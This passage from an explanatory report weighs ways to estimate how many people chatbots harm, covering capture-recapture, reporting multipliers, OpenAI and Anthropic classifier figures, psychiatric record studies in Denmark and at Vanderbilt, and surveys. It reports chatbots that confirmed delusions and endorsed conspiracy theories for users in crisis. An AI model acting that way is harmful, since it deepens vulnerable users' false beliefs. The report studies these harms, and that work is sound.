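The two lists contain only 248 different people, so the formula adds 752 who are on neither list. Because only 12 people are on both lists, the 95% range from chance alone is wide, from roughly 500 to 1,400. The researcher also has to recognize the same person on both lists. If newspapers changed some names and the researcher missed six of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 2,000.

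The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely here, since a reporter who wants to write about chatbot delusions may well start by calling a support group. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and the group introduces reporters to 20 of its members. The reporters find another 40 cases on their own, and about eight of those are also on the group's list. Then 28 people are on both lists, and the formula gives 429, less than half the true number.

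Official records can have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying other registers. The estimate is also too low if dramatic cases are more likely than quiet ones to reach both lists, even when the people who keep them never speak to each other. But if lawyers tell families who are suing to stay away from support groups, too few people will be on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

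### Adding a third list

With only two lists, researchers can't test whether the lists are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes. A third list lets them detect and correct for some kinds of dependence. Suppose hospitals in the same country have records of 250 of the 1,000 cases, and that being in these records has nothing to do with being on the other lists.

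| | Not in hospital records | In hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| On the group's list and in the news | 21 | 7 |
| On the group's list only | 129 | 43 |
| In the news only | 24 | 8 |
| On neither | unknown | 192 |

The hospital patients show how strongly the other two lists are connected. Among them, the odds of being in the news are 7 to 43 for people on the group's list and 8 to 192 for everyone else. The first odds are 3.9 times the second. If the same ratio holds outside the hospitals, the unknown number is:

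3.9 × (129 × 24) ÷ 21 ≈ 576

Adding the 424 people on at least one list gives 1,000, the correct total.

This is a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each number in the table is the sum of a constant, an effect for each list, and an effect for each pair of lists. The seven known numbers are just enough to estimate these seven terms, so analysts assume that there is no additional effect of all three lists together.

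That assumption often fails when one source refers people directly to another. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call people referred this way "precaptured" and show that the standard models can then be seriously wrong. A count of chatbot harms would have this problem if it drew on both a psychiatric ward and a support group to which the ward sends its patients. A different model can sometimes allow for the referrals, but only if the analyst knows about them.

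Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. In the example, one more person on all three lists would raise the unknown number from 576 to about 658. The method works better when the lists are nearly complete. *Prevalence of multiple sclerosis in Liguria region, Italy* started with 3,140 listed patients and estimated a total of 4,030, so the lists held 78% of them. Lists of chatbot harms probably hold a far smaller share, and people who tell no one cannot appear on any list, so no model can estimate their number from the lists alone.

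### Multiplying up from reports

A simpler approach is to multiply the number of reports to account for unreported harms. If people report one harm in 20, the multiplier is 20. However, it is hard to find out what share they report.

Drug-safety researchers estimate underreporting by comparing spontaneous reports with an active search for reactions. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and for artificial tears in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They counted spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold and reactions in an active surveillance study per 10,000 daily doses used. If the active study found 10 reactions per 10,000 doses and the spontaneous system received an average of 0.5 reports, the spontaneous rate would need to be multiplied by 20 to match the active study's rate.

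The best-known summary of such comparisons is a review by Hazell and Shakir. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, it covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. At the median, the true number of reactions would be about 17 times the reported number, and across that range it would be about 6 to 50 times.

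Multipliers vary just as much among reactions that doctors can hardly miss. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, which gives a multiplier of 25. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, which gives a multiplier of 1.4.

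None of these numbers can be applied to chatbots. They describe how often health workers, who usually know which drugs a patient takes, fill in an official form. Most public accounts of chatbot harm come from users, relatives and journalists, and the share of harms they report may change when the subject is in the news. No one has yet searched for every case in a known group of chatbot users, so there is no full count to compare the reports with.

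A first multiplier could come from patients whom doctors have already identified. Researchers might ask the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use whether they or their relatives had ever described the illness in public. If two of them had, the multiplier would be 14, but the 95% range would run from about 4 to 110. It would also apply only to people in psychiatric care. (Mathematically, this is the Lincoln–Petersen formula again, with the patient records as one of the lists.)

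No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate or an under-reporting multiplier for chatbot harms in 2026, or a scale-up survey that corrects for cases friends don't notice. JMIR Publications reported that in a survey of clinicians, 31 of 93 members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry said they had treated at least one case in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. The published results do not include how many such patients each clinician had treated, or how many patients they had seen in all. With those two numbers, researchers could have calculated a rough rate among the clinicians' patients.

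## The view that harm should be counted in the companies' conversation records

On this view, researchers should count harm in the companies' conversation records, because no other single source gives both the number of people harmed and the number of users. OpenAI, for example, holds the conversations that people have with ChatGPT and knows how many people have them. Scott Alexander had to guess how many people his readers knew, and the King's College team could not tell how many people had used a chatbot without coming to harm. Outside researchers can study chat logs that users donate, such as those of the 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but they don't know how many users those people represent.

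Using the records also avoids several of the steps at which reports get lost. Someone who hides a delusion from family and friends may still discuss it with the chatbot, and the company has a record of the conversation even if nobody complains. Each message is dated, and the company knows which model replied. The Human Line Project's form does not collect information about the model.

### OpenAI's estimates

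OpenAI published the best-known figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025. The last column of the table applies them to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
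|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened levels) | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the three groups can't simply be added up. Together they contain between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users, or 1.2 to 3 million people.

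For psychosis and mania, the share of users showing signs is seven times the share of messages showing them. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs, or about one in 35 if they send five times as many. The two suicide figures cannot be compared this way, because the message figure also includes implicit signs.

OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the result. OpenAI also said it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity.

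The same post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users showed signs of illness, so their agreement doesn't show how accurate the 0.07% figure is.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. In February 2026, its *An update on our mental health-related work* put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share were still 0.07%, as it was in October, that would be 630,000 people.

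OpenAI's later safety reports mostly measure how well models reply in difficult test conversations, which is a poor substitute for measuring ordinary use. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental-health test, down from 94.4% for the previous model. Early measurements among real users suggested a slight improvement instead, though with low statistical confidence.

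### Anthropic's study of Claude

Google, Meta and Character.AI do not appear to have published comparable figures. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a more detailed study than OpenAI's. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week in December 2025. Among other things, it measured "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to lead the user to believe something false. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot.

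The team found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% there were signs that distortion had occurred. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. The team also looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential, so dividing the second figure by the first does not give the share of severe conversations that did damage.

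The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is also a coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone. If each user had 20 conversations a week and the severe ones all involved different people, about 1.5% of users would have a severe conversation in a given week. The share would be far lower if a few people had most of them.

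A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. Software development makes up about 40% of Claude conversations, and fewer than 1% of these have even moderate potential for any of the three kinds of distortion in the study, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programming use doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate of severe conversations could fall by more than a quarter without making anyone safer.

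When the team checked the larger model against human raters, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. A moderate conversation graded as severe would still pass this check, and even a few such errors could noticeably raise a figure as low as 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely minimum, since users who later regret what they did may never return to tell Claude. They may be right, but false alarms raise the figure.

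### Why rare signs are hard to count

Both companies rely on classifiers, programs that read a text and decide whether it belongs to a category. Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
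| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of the flags are correct. It wrongly flags only one in 1,000 users without signs, but there are so many of these users that the false flags outnumber the real cases.

If analysts know how often the classifier errs, they can work backward to the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula in 1978:

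true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.07%.

The formula works only if the specificity used is almost exactly right. If analysts assume 99.9% but the true figure is 99.85%, the classifier flags 0.213% of users and the corrected estimate is about 0.126%, nearly double the true share. If the classifier instead flags 0.163% of users at a specificity of 99.85%, the true share is only 0.014%. At a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative number, because false flags alone would be expected to exceed 0.163%.

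To confirm that specificity is within 0.05 percentage points of 99.9%, testers would need to check about 15,000 users who are known to have no signs. A classifier that reads each message separately can wrongly flag no more than about one message in 100,000 if a user who sends 100 messages a week is to have only a one-in-1,000 chance of a false flag that week. Heavy users will get more false flags than light users, which could make heavy use look more dangerous than it is.

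*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much specificity can vary. The researchers tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health company where most of them worked. On 1,800 simulated messages that Verily created, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from another dataset, its specificity fell to 85.9%. If 0.07% of messages were real crises, about 8% of the filter's flags would be correct at the higher specificity, compared with about 0.5% at the lower.

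OpenAI's moderation model reached 99.9% specificity on Verily's messages, but it detected only 42% of the crises. On the other dataset, its specificity was 89.9%. Current models would probably do better, but a company would still have to test them on ordinary conversations, since results from one set of messages may not hold for another.

Independent researchers have had the same difficulty with public chats. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, and it labeled 4.90% as related to mental health under a broad definition. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) explains that the model's specificity was 95% when compared with human ratings of 370 conversations. At that specificity, false positives alone would make up about 5% of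 all conversations, and the corrected share would be slightly below zero. The sample was probably too small to measure specificity well enough. If the true specificity was 97%, which the sample can't rule out, the corrected share is about 2.3%.

There is a way to avoid needing the specificity at all. The company can have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations and then calculate:

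true share = flagged share × share of flags that are right ÷ sensitivity

If reviewers checked 1,000 flagged users, they would find that about 39% of the flags were right, give or take three percentage points, and the estimate would again be about 0.07%. This is a modest amount of reading, even for a company whose reviewers are overstretched, because a count doesn't require anyone to read every disturbing message. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with those messages.

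Sensitivity is harder to check because, in the example, only about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case. Reviewers who read unflagged conversations at random would almost never find one. If the classifier caught 45% of cases instead of 90%, the true share would be twice the estimate, and the company might not notice. OpenAI did not say in October whether it had corrected the 0.07% figure by either method.

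### From a week to a year

A newspaper or a health department may want to know how many people are affected in a year. A weekly share can't answer this without information about how often the same people recur. If the same users show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If every week brings entirely new ones, it is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. In general, with a fixed group of users who are all active every week:

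yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ average number of weeks in which an affected user shows signs

| Weeks with signs per affected user | Yearly share | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 12 | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 0.91% | 7.3 million |
| 1 | 3.64% | 29 million |

Psychosis and mania usually last longer than a week, so the bottom row is unlikely for real cases. But it may describe the false alarms well. If a classifier wrongly flags a different 0.1% of users each week at random, it will flag about 5% of users without any signs at least once in a year. A company that counts everyone it has ever flagged could therefore end up with a list of mostly mistakes.

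OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of different accounts with confirmed signs over 12 months. It would also have to state how many different people used ChatGPT during the year, because people join, leave or use it only in some weeks.

### Signs of distress are not harm

A classifier has only the text of a conversation, whereas a psychiatrist can ask a patient how long he has held a belief and can talk to his wife. The user may be writing a novel or asking on behalf of a brother. Anthropic uses a classifier to decide when to show Claude users a banner with helplines, and it flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. This is sensible for a banner, but counting those flags would overstate the number of people at risk.

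Classifiers can also miss people whose messages look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that warning signs can be spread over separate conversations. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a delusion that grew a little each day over many short chats.

Supporters of counting harm in the records can reply that health agencies track emergency-department patients' complaints without waiting for a diagnosis. That works because researchers can compare the complaints with later diagnoses. A company could make a similar comparison by inviting a sample of flagged and unflagged users to a clinical interview, but none appears to have published such a study.

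A more serious problem is that some users are already distressed or suicidal when they start talking to a chatbot. OpenAI's 0.15% would be the same whether ChatGPT had talked all of these users out of suicide or encouraged them all. Likewise, some of the people with signs of psychosis would have become ill without ChatGPT. The October figures are best understood as rough estimates of how many people in visible distress use ChatGPT, and a headline that presents these people as its victims is wrong.

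The records do contain the chatbot's side of the conversation, so a company could count how often the chatbot replied badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in recent real-world use, compared with the version from August 2025. But it did not publish the rate before or after the update, so the rate could have fallen from 30% of replies to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

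Analysts could use such a rate to detect changes that don't appear in the share of distressed users. In August 2026 the AI evaluation group Transluce reported on simulated conversations with users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. If real conversations have improved as much, the same 0.07% of users would receive far fewer dangerous replies.

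A bad reply is not itself an injury, but the company could look for signs of one in the user's later messages, such as mentions of losing a job or no longer sleeping. It could also check whether delusions were present in the user's first conversations or appeared after months of ordinary use. However, it learns of a hospital stay only if the user mentions it, and a user who has died may look the same in the records as one who has switched to Gemini.

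### When the company measures itself

OpenAI chooses its own definitions and can change them. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on October 27, 2025, gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 50.7% on a test of emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, the report on GPT-5.1 gave the same August version 68.8%. The model was the same, so OpenAI must have changed the test or the grading. The test scored replies, but a count of users could shift in the same way. OpenAI had warned that the test might evolve and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

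The share of public ChatGPT conversations that McBain and colleagues counted depended heavily on their definition. It fell from 4.90% to 0.21%, a 23-fold difference with the same classifier, when they required that a real person be seeking help for a psychological problem. They recommend separate figures for crises, requests for clinical help and everyday emotional conversation.

A company that improves its definition can keep its figures comparable by applying the old and new versions to the same sample of conversations. If the old definition finds 70 cases in 100,000 users and the new one finds 105, analysts can attribute a 50% rise in the published share at the changeover to the new definition rather than to more distress. They should repeat the comparison from time to time, because users' language and the chatbot's behavior will change.

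Companies also have reasons to make themselves look good. Raicu reports that Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, has argued that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. OpenAI put the 65% to 80% improvement in replies in the subtitle of its October post and the shares of distressed users further down. By February 2026, OpenAI also faced so many lawsuits over mental health that a California court had combined some of them into a single proceeding.

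On the other hand, OpenAI published the shares of users voluntarily, and they led to headlines about a million people a week discussing suicide with ChatGPT. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left these figures out. Adler's objection applies better to OpenAI's later disclosures. The company has kept publishing test scores, which it can improve by training better models, but no new shares of users, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem is growing.

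Companies could address some of the suspicion by committing to a publication schedule before they know the results and by publishing their methods in full. Sharma and colleagues released the instructions they gave to their classifiers, so other researchers can test those instructions on public chats. To check whether a company's count is right, outside researchers would also need some access to its records, such as the anonymized information about real conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce.

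## The view that harm should be counted among patients and in population surveys

A company can find messages that look delusional, but it can't examine the person who wrote them. On this view, researchers should count harm among clinicians' patients or in a random sample of the population. Both methods provide a real denominator, the number of patients treated or people surveyed. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that healthcare providers' reports about their own patients are probably the best way to get representative data on chatbot harm.

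### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard carried out the Danish record study in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 1, 2022, and June 12, 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". They used ChatGPT to generate the variants.

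Of 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, covering 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They judged that chatbot use may have contributed to 38 patients' symptoms. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The others had problems such as mania, compulsions or depression. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

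The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, or one in 1,420. Reiter describes the study as covering 1.5 million people, but that is roughly the region's population. Dividing by 1.5 million would make the harm look about 28 times rarer among patients than the study found.

Olsen and colleagues warn that even the correct percentage doesn't show how often patients come to harm, because they searched for only one product by name and staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says he expects that far more cases went undetected.

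The records support this. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note containing any of the search terms, whether or not the use was harmful. If just one patient in ten had used a chatbot by mid-2025, staff had recorded this for about one user in 43. Staff probably record worrying use more often than harmless use, so they may have recorded a larger share of the harms, but nobody knows how much larger.

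The study could also have counted too many people. It counted cases in which chatbot use "potentially contributes" to symptoms, so some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without it. The figure is therefore not a firm minimum for the number of patients harmed.

### The Vanderbilt study

Bergson and colleagues published their study of Vanderbilt's records in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covered 215,712 patients in mental health care, using notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched the notes for AI-related keywords, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and discarded accidental matches. This left 73 patients, of whom 28 met the study's definition of AI psychosis. Those 28 patients are 0.013% of all the patients covered, or about one in 7,700.

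Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 with neutral chatbot use and eight of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. But clinicians may also take a fuller history during a first episode, and so hear more about the patient's chatbot use.

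The 0.013% is easy to misread because only patients with a psychotic diagnosis could become cases, while the denominator included people in treatment for depression, anxiety and other conditions. The paper describes the estimate as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", but that condition applies only to the 28 cases, not to the 215,712 patients. The rate among patients with psychotic disorders would be the 28 cases divided by the number of such patients, which the paper doesn't give. If they were 5% of the total, or about 10,800 people, the rate would be 0.26%, 20 times the published figure. If they were 10%, it would be 0.13%.

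The percentage also understates total conversational harm among the patients. Someone whose eating disorder worsened after a chatbot gave them diet advice could be counted as a case only if they also had a psychotic disorder. In Denmark, 27 of the 38 patients had a main problem other than delusions.

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
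| Patients in the denominator | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Harm counted | Any mental health problem to which chatbot use potentially contributed | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Share of patients | 0.070% | 0.013% |
| Share with delusions or psychosis as the main problem | 0.020% (11 patients) | 0.013% (28 patients) |

The Danish share is more than five times Vanderbilt's, but counting only the 11 patients with delusions removes most of the gap. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the rest. But the agreement isn't strong evidence that either figure is right, because both teams relied on what clinicians happened to write down.

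Neither percentage is a yearly rate. A patient who had one appointment in January 2023 counts in both denominators for the whole study, even though ChatGPT was then two months old and the hospital never learned what happened to the patient later. A better denominator would be the total time patients were under observation.

### Surveys of clinicians

Clinicians may remember cases that a keyword search misses. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarizes a New York Times inquiry in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experience with patients who used chatbots. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number Bergson and colleagues found in the whole medical center over more than three years.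 The psychologist may see an unusual number of psychotic patients, but other clinicians there may also have missed cases or left the chatbot out of their notes.

A forensic psychiatrist in California told the newspaper that she had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies over one year, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them. This is about 7%, with a 95% range from roughly 1% to 22%. People facing such charges are an extremely unusual group, and a journalist looking for such cases is more likely to hear from clinicians who have seen one.

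The American Psychological Association (APA) tried to avoid this problem by inviting a random sample of licensed US psychologists in April 2026. According to the APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 1,242 completed the survey, and 15% of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The APA doesn't give the size of that group, but 77% of all respondents had patients who talked about AI in therapy, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Even if all of these psychologists belonged to the group, the 15% would be only about 12% of all respondents.

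It would be a worse mistake to conclude that 15% of patients are developing delusions. A psychologist who has treated 100 people needs only one such patient to answer yes. If each patient has the same small chance *p* of being a case, independently of the others, the share of psychologists with at least one case among *n* patients is:

share of psychologists = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 15% of psychologists have seen a case and each has 100 patients, *p* is 1 − 0.85^(1/100), or about 0.16%, which is about one patient in 616. The table shows how the result changes with the number of patients per psychologist and the share of psychologists who have actually seen a case.

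| Psychologists with at least one case | 50 patients each | 100 patients each | 200 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.32% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 12% | 0.26% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| 5.6% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

The bottom row allows for bias in who replied. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) gives a response rate of 6.3%. If psychologists who had seen a case were three times as likely to respond as those who had not, a true share of 5.6% would appear as 15% in the results.

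The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If they are concentrated among a few specialists, more patients are affected than the formula implies. Suppose 15 of 100 psychologists have each seen seven cases, as the one at Vanderbilt has, and all 100 have treated 100 patients each. Then 105 of 10,000 patients, or about 1%, are cases. The APA could have narrowed the range considerably by asking psychologists how many patients they had treated and how many of those had developed delusions.

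A survey's published result also has to match the question asked. In the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey, a third of clinicians said yes when asked about patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. But the summary from JMIR Publications describes the same third as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. These are very different experiences, and using AI for mental health purposes can be entirely harmless.

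### What population surveys have measured so far

Population surveys can include people who never see a clinician, but many recent ones measure how people use chatbots, not whether they are harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* lists nationally representative surveys in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship. In the UK, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

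Other surveys measure opinions about the harm, which respondents can hold without knowing anyone who has been hurt. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 randomly selected US adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite.

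Researchers have asked more directly about symptoms in samples that don't represent the population. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. In this higher-risk group, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the other AI users. In the same group, 18% believed they had discovered hidden truths through AI, compared with 4% of the others.

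People can agree with a survey statement without having a delusion. The most popular statement was that AI systems are essentially an attempt by powerful people to control the world, and 31% of the higher-risk group and 15% of the others agreed with it. Many people might mean that as a political opinion. Buck and Maheux also point out that they can't tell from their data whether chatbots harmed these users, since people who already have paranoid thoughts are likely to discuss them with a chatbot.

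The Collective Intelligence Project gave established questionnaires on delusional thinking and problematic chatbot use to 1,055 people in what it calls a "semi-representative" global sample. It published correlations between the scores, but not the share of people who scored above a clinical threshold, so it didn't report a prevalence either.

Dependence is common enough for an ordinary survey to measure, but researchers would first have to agree on the questions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own reports of dependence on AI did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent. A survey that counted hours of use would therefore identify different people from one that asked whether they relied on chatbots too much. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 5.5% of 1,805 US adults under 50 said they regularly spent hours discussing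 their mental health with AI. Some of these heavy users may have benefited from it.

### Why careless answers can swamp a rare condition

Some people answer surveys at random, or say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) put several trap questions to 11,114 US adults who had signed up for online surveys themselves instead of being selected at random. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist. In all, 18% gave at least one such answer. The 5.5% of heavy users in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* also came from a commercial online panel, so such respondents could make up a large part of that figure.

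The problem is especially bad among people who claim to be Hispanic or under 30, and Buck and Maheux surveyed only young adults. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an earlier test in which 12% of respondents under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine. It also discusses an online poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

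Random samples greatly reduce the problem but do not remove it. In panels that Pew and others recruit at random, 1% to 2% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 16 questions about mostly uncommon characteristics, a combination almost nobody really has. Gallup (2026) warns that the payments that keep people in such panels may also encourage careless answers.

If even 1% of respondents answer yes carelessly, a survey can greatly overestimate how common a rare condition is. Suppose that one adult in 5,000 has had AI-associated psychosis in the past year, and researchers survey a random sample of 10,000 adults. Two people answer yes because they have had it, and about 100 answer yes because they weren't paying attention. The estimated rate is about 1%, which is about 50 times the true rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false answers grows along with the number of true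 ones.

Careless answers can also create a link between two unrelated things. Anyone who agreed with everything in Buck and Maheux's survey would have been put in the higher-risk group and would have endorsed every strange belief about AI. If 25 of the 846 users had done this, they would be 25 of the 41 higher-risk users who agreed that AI gave them facts about others' plans to harm them. Without them, the share of the higher-risk group who agreed would fall from 17% to about 7%, still above the 3% in the other group. Buck and Maheux did remove 44 people who failed an attention check, but Mercer notes that many such checks miss most bogus respondents and sometimes catch honest ones.

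Trap questions about impossible experiences work better. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 ordinary questions, and removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this to 1%. Researchers studying chatbots could add a few invented products or symptoms to their questionnaires and publish how many people claimed to have used or experienced them.

They could also have clinicians interview everyone who reports psychotic symptoms. In the example, 102 interviews would find the two real cases if both people had answered honestly. But two cases are too few for a useful estimate, because the 95% range would run from about one in 41,000 to one in 1,400. Finding 50 cases would take a sample of 250,000 people.

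Population surveys measure common harms much better than rare ones. If 5% of adults had lost sleep or stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot, a random sample of 3,500 would include about 175 of them. The margin of error would be less than one percentage point, and careless answers from another 1% would raise the estimate only from 5% to 6%. Researchers should therefore look for psychosis mainly in medical records and for dependence mainly in surveys.

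### What clinicians don't hear

The most serious objection to using records is that clinicians rarely ask about chatbots and patients rarely bring them up. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who had used chatbots for such support, and 64% of the 111 who were in psychological treatment at the time had not told their therapist about the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention using a chatbot may not reveal what they told it. A clinician might then record only "uses ChatGPT" for a patient who discusses a conspiracy with it every night.

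Many people who come to harm never see a mental health professional. Most people in the Human Line Project's accounts had not been hospitalized. The share who never see a professional is probably smaller for severe psychosis, because relatives or the police often take the person to a doctor, and much larger for dependence. A rate among patients also can't simply be applied to everyone else. The Washington Times reports that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to seek advice from chatbots.

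Population surveys reach some of the people whom clinicians don't see, but they tend to miss anyone who is in hospital, homeless or too suspicious to answer questions. The two methods complement each other, although adding their totals would count some people twice.

Publicity can also affect clinical notes. The number of Danish notes about chatbots rose during the study, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among staff. Researchers can partly allow for this by tracking notes about harmless use as well as notes about harm. If both kinds rise at the same rate, awareness or growing use is a more likely explanation than greater danger.

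### Asking every patient

These objections would be much weaker if clinicians asked all patients the same questions. Bergson and colleagues conclude that routine assessment of AI use "appears warranted". Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations* (2026) reports that researchers who tested ChatGPT's replies to psychotic messages also want clinicians to ask about chatbots routinely. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what purpose, and how this affects work and relationships.

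The most detailed proposal comes from Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*. They suggest questions on five subjects:

- AI use: which tools the patient uses, how often, and what personal information they share.
- Why: what the patient gets from AI that other people or services don't provide.
- Attachment: how the patient would describe the relationship, and what it is like to be unable to use AI.
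- Reality and risk: whether AI has changed the patient's beliefs or decisions about treatment, and whether they have discussed suicide with it.
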